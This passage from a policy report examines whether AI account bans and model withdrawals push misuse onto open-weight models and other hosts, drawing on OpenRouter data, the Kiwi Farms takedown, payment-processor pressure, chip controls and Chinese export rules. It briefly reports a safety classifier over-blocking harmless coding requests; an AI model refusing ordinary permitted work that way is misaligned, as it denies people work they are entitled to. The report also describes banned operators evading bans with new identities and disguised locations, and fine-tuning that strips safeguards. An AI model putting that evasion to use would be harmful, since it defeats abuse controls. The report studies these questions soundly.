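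Still, the result is a good reason not to infer harm directly from benchmark scores. If most tasks are easy enough for both models, users lose little by switching to the weaker one. This is probably true of much ordinary fraud and propaganda, which needs fluent text more than rare expertise. It is less likely to be true of attack development, where the best closed models in the AISI and CAISI tests took full control of the target program in 20 of 41 cases on average and Kimi K3 never did.

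After Fable 5 returned, only 27% of its former users' labelled pull requests named it. The model had also become less attractive, so this low share doesn't show that the shutdown had taught them to do without it. Anthropic had added a stricter classifier, which blocked harmless coding requests more often. Subscribers could spend at most half of their weekly allowance on the model, and after 7 July they had to buy credits to use it. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026) reports that in August, Fable 5 accounted for only about 11% of what American customers spent on Anthropic's tools. Many of those customers had presumably never used it before the shutdown, so price probably explains much of its low use.

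### Why OpenRouter's figures cannot prove displacement

Some people said the shutdown changed their minds about closed models. Haitham Mengad, who co-founded a music company and had relied on Fable 5, told AFP that it was "a powerful moment" for seeing open models as an alternative. According to the same eNCA report, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. Together, these seem to show customers moving to models that nobody could switch off.

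The timing does not fit, because the weekly shares *Quantitative Analysis* published for June show the three companies already at a combined 33% in the week before Fable 5 was released.

| Week in June 2026 | Google, Anthropic and OpenAI | Anthropic alone | Zhipu's GLM models | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2–8** | 33.0% | 19.1% | about 0% | Fable 5 not yet released |
| **9–15** | 32.3% | 20.7% | about 0% | Fable 5 released, then withdrawn |
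| **16–22** | 29.7% | 17.7% | 4.7% | Zhipu published GLM-5.2's weights |
| **23–29** | 29.4% | 17.6% | 6.7% | Fable 5 still unavailable |

The blog may have calculated its shares differently from AFP, so the match at 33% could be a coincidence. But another compilation of OpenRouter data, *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026), also dates the change to the spring. Closed models led 60% to 40% in March, and by mid-June the proportions had reversed. Most of that shift must have happened before 12 June.

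The three companies lost another three percentage points of share during the shutdown. Some of that may be displacement, but a company's share can also fall without customers leaving if total traffic grows. Anthropic's traffic fell from 5.95 trillion tokens in the week of the withdrawal to 5.63 trillion two weeks later, while OpenRouter's total grew from about 29 trillion to 32 trillion. If Anthropic's traffic had held steady, its share would still have dropped to about 18.6%, so growth elsewhere accounts for roughly two-thirds of the decline in its share.

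Zhipu's gains also followed its own release more closely than the shutdown. On Monday 15 June, the first working day without Fable 5, Zhipu's older GLM-5.1 model handled about 50 billion tokens, slightly fewer than on a typical day earlier in the month. Traffic to Zhipu's models rose to 262 billion tokens the next day, when GLM-5.2 appeared, and to 600 billion the day after. The shutdown may have made people more eager to try the new model, but a cheap and capable release would have attracted customers anyway.

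OpenRouter is also an unusual place to look for displacement, because its customers can already switch models easily and its data leave out people who use Claude or ChatGPT directly. The data count tokens rather than people, so a few busy agents can outweigh thousands of individuals. Even on OpenRouter, *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that only 35.8% of applications used two or more models in the latest month of its data. Oren Michels, who runs the company Barndoor AI, told AFP that nobody buys from only one AI company any more. He could still be right about companies, because one company can have several applications, each with its own model.

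That study used licensed records of individual customers, which end in April. With later records of the same kind, researchers could answer much of the question by comparing customers who had used Fable 5 with similar ones who had not, and checking whether the Fable 5 users moved to open models more quickly after 12 June.

### People who say they were banned by mistake

Losing a whole account is closer to deplatforming than losing one model, but the evidence from ordinary people who have lost one is only their own testimony. In *How an erroneous ban led me to discover a thriving ecosystem*, a security professional describes losing all access to Anthropic's services without warning after about a year as a customer. The writer believes legitimate security research triggered the ban, and says an appeal had gone almost two months without a proper answer. In the meantime, the writer had switched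 to OpenCode with models from MiniMax and Moonshot AI. Jobs that used to cost over $10 now cost about 10 cents, with results the writer considered nearly as good.

Only Anthropic knows what prompted this ban, so readers cannot judge whether it was a mistake. The writer also had reasons to play down the loss, and someone who found the alternatives useless might not have written a post like this. Still, critics of restrictions expect skilled customers to leave monitored services and find no reason to return, and the post describes such a case.

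Google customers made similar complaints during the OpenClaw bans. In the forum thread *$250/mo Ultra Subscriber Banned Without Warning*, several described days without a reply from support while Google kept charging them. One was moving to Claude Code and another planned to shop around, but others thought the rules had been clear and Google was right to enforce them. The thread may underrepresent people who quietly accepted the ban, since they had little reason to post.

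The number of successful appeals is an unreliable measure of mistaken bans. Anthropic has reversed only a small share of the bans that people appealed, but some people with good grounds never appeal, and a company can reject valid appeals. A mistaken ban prevents no harm and may send a paying customer to a service with less oversight.

### When a ban could increase total harm

A ban can reduce the harm that banned people do and still increase total harm, if it also brings new people to the service they move to. In a hypothetical example, a developer bans 100 people who each cause one unit of harm. Thirty give up, and the other 70 move to a host whose model is 80% as useful to them, so they now cause 70 × 0.8 = 56 units. The ban has cut the harm this group causes by almost half.

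Now suppose the move makes the new host better known, and 60 people who were never banned start misusing its model too. They add 60 × 0.8 = 48 units of harm, bringing the total to 104, slightly more than before the ban. In general, total harm is the model's usefulness multiplied by the number of people misusing it, both movers and newcomers. With a model 80% as useful, 125 people cause 100 units of harm, so the ban increases total harm once more than 55 newcomers join the 70 people who moved.

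The result is sensitive to the first two numbers, as these variations on the same invented example show.

| Banned people who move | Usefulness of the new model | Harm they still cause | Newcomers needed to cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **70** | 100% | 70 | 30 |
| **70** | 80% | 56 | 55 |
| **30** | 80% | 24 | 95 |
| **70** | 40% | 28 | 180 |

A wide capability gap therefore protects against newcomers as well as banned users. The calculation assumes that harm falls in proportion to usefulness, which is often wrong. A model that is 80% as good may write equally effective phishing emails but be no help with an attack that needs every step to succeed.

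The newcomers are the most doubtful part of the example. They count against the ban only if they misuse a model and would not have done so without the ban. Someone who tries GLM-5.2 because it is cheap does not count, nor does a developer who switches to it after losing Fable 5 and keeps writing ordinary software. Nobody has measured how many harmful users a ban attracts to another service, and the OpenRouter figures cannot be used to count them because they do not separate harmful use from other use.

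The 80% in the example becomes 100% once open-weight models catch up with the model that banned people lost, so the ban's benefit shrinks within months when measured against the harm they did before. But the closed model will have improved as well, and without the ban these people would be using the newer version. The ban may therefore still keep them from doing as much harm as they could have with continued access, for as long as closed models stay ahead.

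## Whether the hosts that take in banned users and models can be reached

A ban achieves less if another host accepts whatever the first one removed. Campaigners, governments and other companies can pressure that second host, often through the firms that supply it with servers, payments or protection from cyberattacks. In 2022 several internet companies tried to force the harassment forum Kiwi Farms offline, and researchers measured the results.

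### The campaign against Kiwi Farms

The forum Kiwi Farms had been online for about ten years. Its members harassed people and published their private details, and some of those people killed themselves. In August 2022 a member falsely told Canadian police that a transgender activist had committed murders, to get armed officers sent to her home. On 22 August she launched a Twitter campaign to make Cloudflare stop protecting the forum from denial-of-service attacks, which knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic.

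*No Easy Way Out* uses 10.1 million public posts by 59,160 Kiwi Farms users, covering the forum's history up to the end of 2022. It also uses 525,000 messages from the forum's Telegram channels, 4.6 million posts from the rival forum Lolcow Farm, and estimates of traffic to six Kiwi Farms web addresses.

| Date in 2022 | What happened | Effect on the forum |
|---|---|---|
| **23 August** | A large denial-of-service attack | Posts fell by about 35% but recovered the next day |
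| **3 September** | Cloudflare withdrew its protection | Activity fell by about 20%, and the forum stayed up at a Russian address |
| **5 September** | The Russian company DDoS-Guard withdrew too | The Russian address went down, and activity fell much further |
| **18–26 September** | Every address was unavailable | Posting stopped |
| **27 September** | The operator restored the forum | It ran stably for about a month |
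| **23–29 October** | Major network companies refused to carry its traffic | Posting stopped again |
| **30 October** | The operator restored it a second time | It stayed up, with about half its earlier activity |

Cloudflare's withdrawal briefly drew more attention to the forum, with searches for it rising sevenfold and visits jumping for a few days. As each web address failed, visitors tried the next one, and much of the conversation moved to Telegram. On some days in October and November, the forum and its Telegram channels together had more messages than the forum alone had before the campaign. Most people returned to the forum once it was stable. The researchers found no significant move to Lolcow Farm.

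The members who stayed posted almost as often as before, so activity fell mainly because people left. About half of the most active members stayed, compared with 13% of casual ones. The halving of daily activity is a better measure of the campaign's effect than the 13% figure, which probably exaggerates it because the researchers counted everyone who had posted since 2013. Someone who wrote a single comment in 2014 and never returned would count as a casual member who left.

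Like the communities that left Reddit, the forum seems to have lost much of its normal supply of new members. According to the counts in *No Easy Way Out*, it gained roughly 1,900 new posters in the seven weeks before the Twitter campaign, or about 37 a day. In the 17 weeks after Cloudflare withdrew, 1,571 new usernames appeared, or about 13 a day. The paper nevertheless describes the campaign as drawing in many newcomers, whose posts were about twice as toxic as usual in the first two weeks, so publicity may have attracted a more hostile group.

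### Why the forum came back

Reddit controls the platform and data behind its subreddits, so it can permanently delete a community's posts. The operator of Kiwi Farms had his own copy of the forum and could restore it wherever he found a willing supplier. When two replacement companies also refused to protect the site, he built his own defence against attacks, and he eventually hosted the forum through a company he had founded.

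His opponents gave up sooner. The Twitter campaign peaked at nearly 900 tweets in a day, dropped below 100 a day within a few weeks and almost stopped two weeks after that. The activist who started the campaign announced that the forum was dead. When the forum came back, there was no comparable surge of tweets.

The researchers doubt that a government could have done better by taking each supplier to court. Companies acting on their own needed hours or days to respond to the operator's moves, while a regulator seeking a series of court orders might need months. They think a takedown is unlikely to last unless the authorities can arrest the operator or otherwise stop him from rebuilding. That would have been difficult here because he had publicly condemned members' crimes.

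If the campaign aimed to close Kiwi Farms, it failed, but it did cut activity by half for at least two months after the forum's final recovery. Nobody had data on how much harassment members carried out offline, so it is unclear whether their victims were any safer.

Some suppliers were much harder to replace than others. In May 2023 the Greek company Harica said it would revoke the certificates for the forum's address on the anonymity network Tor. It postponed the decision a day later, after someone pointed out that only one other company issued them. Pressure on one of only two suppliers could shut down part of a host, while a supplier with many competitors may take only a weekend to replace.

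This is a useful test for AI hosts, although a drop in visitors may overstate the reduction in harm. A forum that loses half its visitors has probably lost much of its capacity to do harm, but people who stop visiting a model host may already have downloaded the files they came for.

### Payment companies

Card payments are an obvious way to pressure hosts because a few companies handle so many of them. In July 2025 Tensor.Art, a site for sharing image models and generating pictures, announced that it was "temporarily" restricting pornographic material and depictions of real celebrities. It blamed payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. The restrictions covered models and tools as well as finished pictures, and took effect within days.

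404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that Civitai first banned several kinds of sexual content. The site also stopped creators from earning money from the likenesses of real people and made that material harder to find, much as Reddit quarantines a forum before banning it. Despite these concessions, its card service ended on 23 May 2025, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. Two months later, after banning models of real people altogether, Civitai still had no card processor.

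Civitai eventually turned a filtered version of its site into a separate one for non-sexual content, with its own currency that customers could buy by card. The original site continued without card payments. The payment processors therefore made explicit material harder to pay for, but they did not drive Civitai out of business or force it to drop such material entirely.

In August 2025, 47 state and territory attorneys general wrote to payment platforms and search engines, asking them to take stronger action against fake intimate images (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Urges Tech Companies*, 2025). The recipients included Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and Google (NAAG, *State and Territory Attorneys General Urge Tech and Payment Platforms*, 2025). The letters could not compel the companies to act. Pressure on search engines might be especially useful against casual offenders,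 who are the most likely to give up if the first page of results offers them nothing.

Payment companies have much less influence over a host that charges nothing. Visa, Mastercard and PayPal refused to serve Kiwi Farms in 2016, and the forum kept growing. A volunteer archive of small model files is similarly cheap to run. A website that generates images for customers has to pay for computing for each image, so losing card payments should hurt it more.

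Relying on payment companies also raises a problem of legitimacy. Tensor.Art restricted pornography in general, although much of it is lawful and involves nobody's likeness. Its users could not appeal to a court, because no court had made the decision. Researchers who studied Kiwi Farms argue that taking down a site should depend on a law that defines what is illegal and a neutral person who decides whether the site has broken it. Payment companies act faster partly because they need neither.

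### Model hosts and the companies behind them

Model hosts can act most directly because they can delete a file or close an account without anyone else's help. 404 Media called Civitai's ban on models of real people a major blow to the trade in non-consensual images, but thousands of the deleted files soon reappeared on Hugging Face. One host's rules therefore have little effect unless the others enforce similar ones.

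Developers can also set conditions in the licences of their open-weight models, but these are hard to enforce once people have the files. CFG gives the example of Meta, whose models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes even though their licence prohibited it. Meta could sue a company that broke the licence if it learned of the breach and a court had jurisdiction over the company, but it could not switch the model off.

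Model hosts also depend on suppliers. In late 2023 the cloud company OctoML stopped working with Civitai after reporters revealed that people were using the site to make images that might count as child sexual abuse material. OctoML had first tried a content filter. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reports that Civitai responded by looking for another provider and telling its millions of users to complain to OctoML. Civitai was still one of the largest model hosts in 2025.

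Infrastructure that only carries requests to a closed model is easier to replace. In 2026 the operator of the platform for life scientists returned to Claude within days of losing the network that disguised its location. Parler had needed more than a month to return after Amazon stopped hosting it, probably because it had to move an entire social network, while the operator mainly needed new accounts and another route to Claude.

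Cloud companies may have more influence over people who want to run the largest open-weight models, because those models need expensive data-centre chips. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Unbundling AI Openness*, criticise policymakers for treating a model as simply open or closed. They divide AI into components, including computing power, data, weights and records of how people use a system, each of which can be more or less open. On this view, some components can still be controlled after the weights are published. For example, a cloud company can refuse to rent machines to someone who runs an altered model, if it knows what the customer is doing.

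That condition is hard to meet. A company that rents out bare machines normally has no reason to read what its customers run on them, and many customers choose such services for their privacy. An inference host, by contrast, loads the model itself and handles each request, so it could apply the same checks as a closed model's developer. But some hosts sell altered models as a feature, and somebody else would have to make them apply those checks.

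### Identity checks and shared intelligence

Account bans are easy to evade when a new account needs only a new email address. Identity checks would make evasion harder by linking each account to a person or company. A developer could then recognise a banned customer who returned, and a cloud company would know who had rented its machines.

The operator of the platform for life scientists returned under new identities despite Anthropic's existing checks, which mainly apply after a user shows signs of abuse. Checking everyone's identity at sign-up would stop this, at least for people without forged or borrowed documents. It would not identify the customers of a reseller with a valid account, or someone using a key stolen from a verified company.

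Better identity checks could also make restrictions narrower. With reliable records of nationality, Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 running for its American customers in June 2026 instead of switching it off for everyone. It is debatable whether that would have been better, since such records would also have made it easier for a government to exclude people by nationality.

Under universal checks, developers would hold identity documents alongside very private conversations, which would make a data breach much worse. Some people have no suitable documents, and others, such as dissidents, have good reasons not to give their names. Strict checks might also send ordinary customers to open-weight models or less careful hosts, the displacement that Gomes warns about. A reasonable compromise would be to require identification only for the most dangerous capabilities, such as advanced virology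 or cyberattacks.

Developers can extend the reach of their bans by telling one another whom they have banned. The clearest example of one company's ban carrying over to a rival is the Kenyan case, in which OpenAI tipped off Anthropic.

Sharing intelligence worked because both companies employ investigators and wanted to act. A warning is much less useful to a host that advertises its refusal to monitor customers, and when someone runs a model at home, there is no company to warn. Sharing therefore leaves banned users with fewer monitored services to choose from but doesn't affect the alternatives, and it could make those alternatives more attractive to persistent offenders.

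If every large developer copied the others' bans, one false accusation could exclude a person from most of the best models. At present, a customer wrongly banned by one developer can still turn to a competitor. Companies could reduce this risk by sharing the evidence, such as patterns of behaviour or the addresses of fake websites, and investigating for themselves before closing an account.

### Laws on intimate images

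Laws against publishing fake intimate images apply whichever model made them. The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made with AI. It also gave online platforms a year to set up a process for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

This gives a victim some protection even when the image came from a copied model on a private computer, because the platform showing it can be identified even if the offender is anonymous. The law can also be narrower than a payment company's rules, because it covers only nonconsensual sexual images of real people.

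Such laws may influence model hosts too. Civitai cited new regulations as well as its payment processors when it banned models of real people, but it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

The main weakness of the Take It Down Act is timing. Removal within two days helps, but classmates may have seen and saved a fake nude by then. If a picture circulates only in private messages, no one may ever request its removal. The Act also does little about the models, so a person can lawfully keep a tool even if publishing the images it is most obviously used to make would be a crime. Lawmakers could ban tools designed to make fake nudes, but general image editors that can undress someone in a photograph also have legitimate uses, such as removing a stain from a shirt.

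### Tying openness to evidence of safety

All of these measures apply only after a model is available. CFG proposes acting earlier, through tiered release, in which a developer would open a model further only when there was credible evidence that people could not easily misuse it or that others could manage the risks.

A developer might first offer a new model through its own servers, where it could watch for misuse and withdraw access. It might then give the weights to a small number of outside researchers, who would try to remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. The developer could publish the weights if the altered model proved no more dangerous than what was already available, but would keep them private if the model offered serious help with a biological weapon. This order leaves publication, the only step that can't be reversed, until last.

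CFG proposes that developers and their investors build in safeguards, independent evaluators set thresholds and test models against them, and governments enforce the rules and prepare for failures. The proposal covers only advanced models. Some of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face in mid-2025 were about 400 times larger than others, and putting the smallest through the same tests as the largest would make little sense.

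Parts of this system exist, but developers mostly follow it by choice. In July 2025, the European Union published a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply with its AI Act. The code recommends safety measures before release for both open and closed models, with the caveat that developers will struggle to monitor open models afterwards. When CFG reviewed other countries that month, the United States had no enforceable rules on releasing open weights, and Britain had none aimed specifically at them. China regulated generative AI services, but focused more on content and users' rights than on dangerous capabilities.

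Voluntary commitments have already proved unreliable. In 2025 Meta published its most advanced models without a public assessment against its own safety framework, which did not require one. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether Meta had tested the models thoroughly, tested them badly or skipped some of the tests.

Supporters of open models object that tiered release puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nobody can prove that a general-purpose model is safe in every setting, so a cautious evaluator could delay almost any release. Small developers might also be unable to afford the tests. CFG answers that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, and that a mistaken release cannot be reversed. This answer is convincing for models close to a dangerous threshold, but much less so for the many models well below it.

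The harder problem is that a tiered system among American and European developers would not stop a capable Chinese laboratory from publishing its weights, which people anywhere could then download. The system would still delay access to new capabilities if the participating developers were ahead, as they were throughout 2026, but only by as many months as they led.

### Building controls into chips

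Gomes and others would put some of the controls in the hardware that runs AI. The simplest version checks where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long it takes to return an answer signed with a built-in secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signals travelled at most 2,000 kilometres in total and the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A slow answer is less informative, because ordinary network delays could explain it. But to get a fast answer for a chip on the other side of the world, someone would have to move the chip closer or steal its key.

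A stricter version would require a chip to have a signed licence, renewed every few weeks, and the chip would slow down or stop without it. Regulators could then refuse to renew the licence of a smuggled chip, or of a data centre that broke the rules. A third idea is for chips to keep a tamper-proof record of large computations, so that an inspector could check whether someone had trained a powerful model.

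Location checks are the closest to ordinary use. The Chip Security Act, which US senators introduced in May 2025, would require them on advanced chips that American companies export. By the end of that year, Nvidia had built optional software that estimates a chip's location from communication delays. Licensing is further from ordinary use because it would have to withstand owners with physical access to the chip, plenty of money and years to look for a flaw.

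Nvidia strongly opposes any built-in way to disable its chips, arguing that hackers and hostile governments would try to exploit it. The concern is serious because one stolen signing key could put hospitals and banks at risk, not just criminals. Foreign customers would also have to trust the US government never to use the mechanism in a trade dispute. Some would buy Chinese chips instead, which the mechanism wouldn't cover.

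Even perfect hardware controls would miss much of the misuse in the published cases. Location checks can detect large-scale chip smuggling, but not whether someone is using a chip to generate an advertisement or a fake nude. Controls on new data-centre chips would also leave out the millions of graphics cards already in people's homes, which can run smaller models. Hardware controls would therefore work better against governments and large companies than against the individuals developers usually ban.

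### China's draft export controls

People who move to open-weight models depend heavily on a few Chinese companies. If Beijing stopped those companies from publishing their best models, the supply might shrink. Trivium China, a research firm, reported in July 2026 that Beijing was moving to limit the spread of the country's open models abroad while Washington was moving to limit their entry.

On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, which would ban the export of some and require a licence for others. The commerce ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, including by systems that write and modify malicious software on their own, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

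According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), the technology behind a large model would need a licence if the model used at least 10²⁶ calculations in training, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the ten most capable models in the world. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed the parameter threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters but meets the ranking condition.

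Most of these models would still be exempt from the controls. The commerce ministry's notice, 商务部 (2026), exempts technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic publication. The exemption covers DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, but not ERNIE 5.0, which is closed. This is sensible, because a licence requirement could not retrieve files that people around the world have already downloaded.

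The rules for future models matter more for supply. Companies that want to publish a restricted model would qualify for an automatic licence, which the ministry's spokesperson described as close to immediate approval on filing (谢 and 黄, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). Companies would normally also need a licence to install a restricted model on servers abroad. No licence would be needed to use one through an app, a website or an API, so someone banned from ChatGPT could still open an account with a Chinese developer.

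The first result suggests little has changed so far. Exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since 16 October, while the ministry works on the final rules. Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account affiliated with state television, according to which DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration needed to publish models openly and license them overseas by 22 October.

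The proposal would still give Beijing a power it could use more strictly later. Officials would know about major releases in advance, and they could delay a normally automatic licence without much public explanation. AsiaOne notes that in July the authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models. Companies that expect trouble might also choose to keep their best models closed.

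Even a strict policy might only delay releases. In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce promised to take technologies off its list of export bans and restrictions once they were no longer advanced. A model that ranks among the world's ten best this year will probably drop out of that group by next year, and its developer might then be free to publish it.

A long enough delay would reduce some kinds of harm. Suppose Chinese developers stopped publishing new weights when the best open models were six months behind the closed frontier. If no other developer filled the gap, the best open models would be 18 months behind a year later. Someone banned from a closed model would then lose much more by switching to an open one, particularly for long and difficult work such as developing software attacks. But the open models would still be as good at writing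 phishing emails and making fake nudes as they were when the releases stopped. Developers in other countries could also publish new open models, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

### Copies on private machines

None of these measures can retrieve a model that someone has already downloaded and runs on their own hardware. The user needs no card processor, cloud account or identity check, and no developer sees the requests. New rules on release or export come too late for that copy, and controls on new chips do not affect a graphics card the user already has.

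The police can seize a computer if they have grounds to search it, but they have to identify a suspect first. They usually need evidence from outside the machine, such as a victim's complaint, a payment or a message to an accomplice. A person who makes fake images and never shows them to anyone may leave no such evidence.

Most harmful uses of a model eventually involve people or services beyond the user's own computer. A fraudster has to contact victims and collect their money, and a propagandist needs an audience. Social networks weakened the covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, for example, by removing its accounts. Banks, email providers and social networks can act against these uses without knowing which model produced the material. This works less well against a software attack, which the victim may not notice until the damage is done, or against someone who uses a model's help to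 build a weapon in private.
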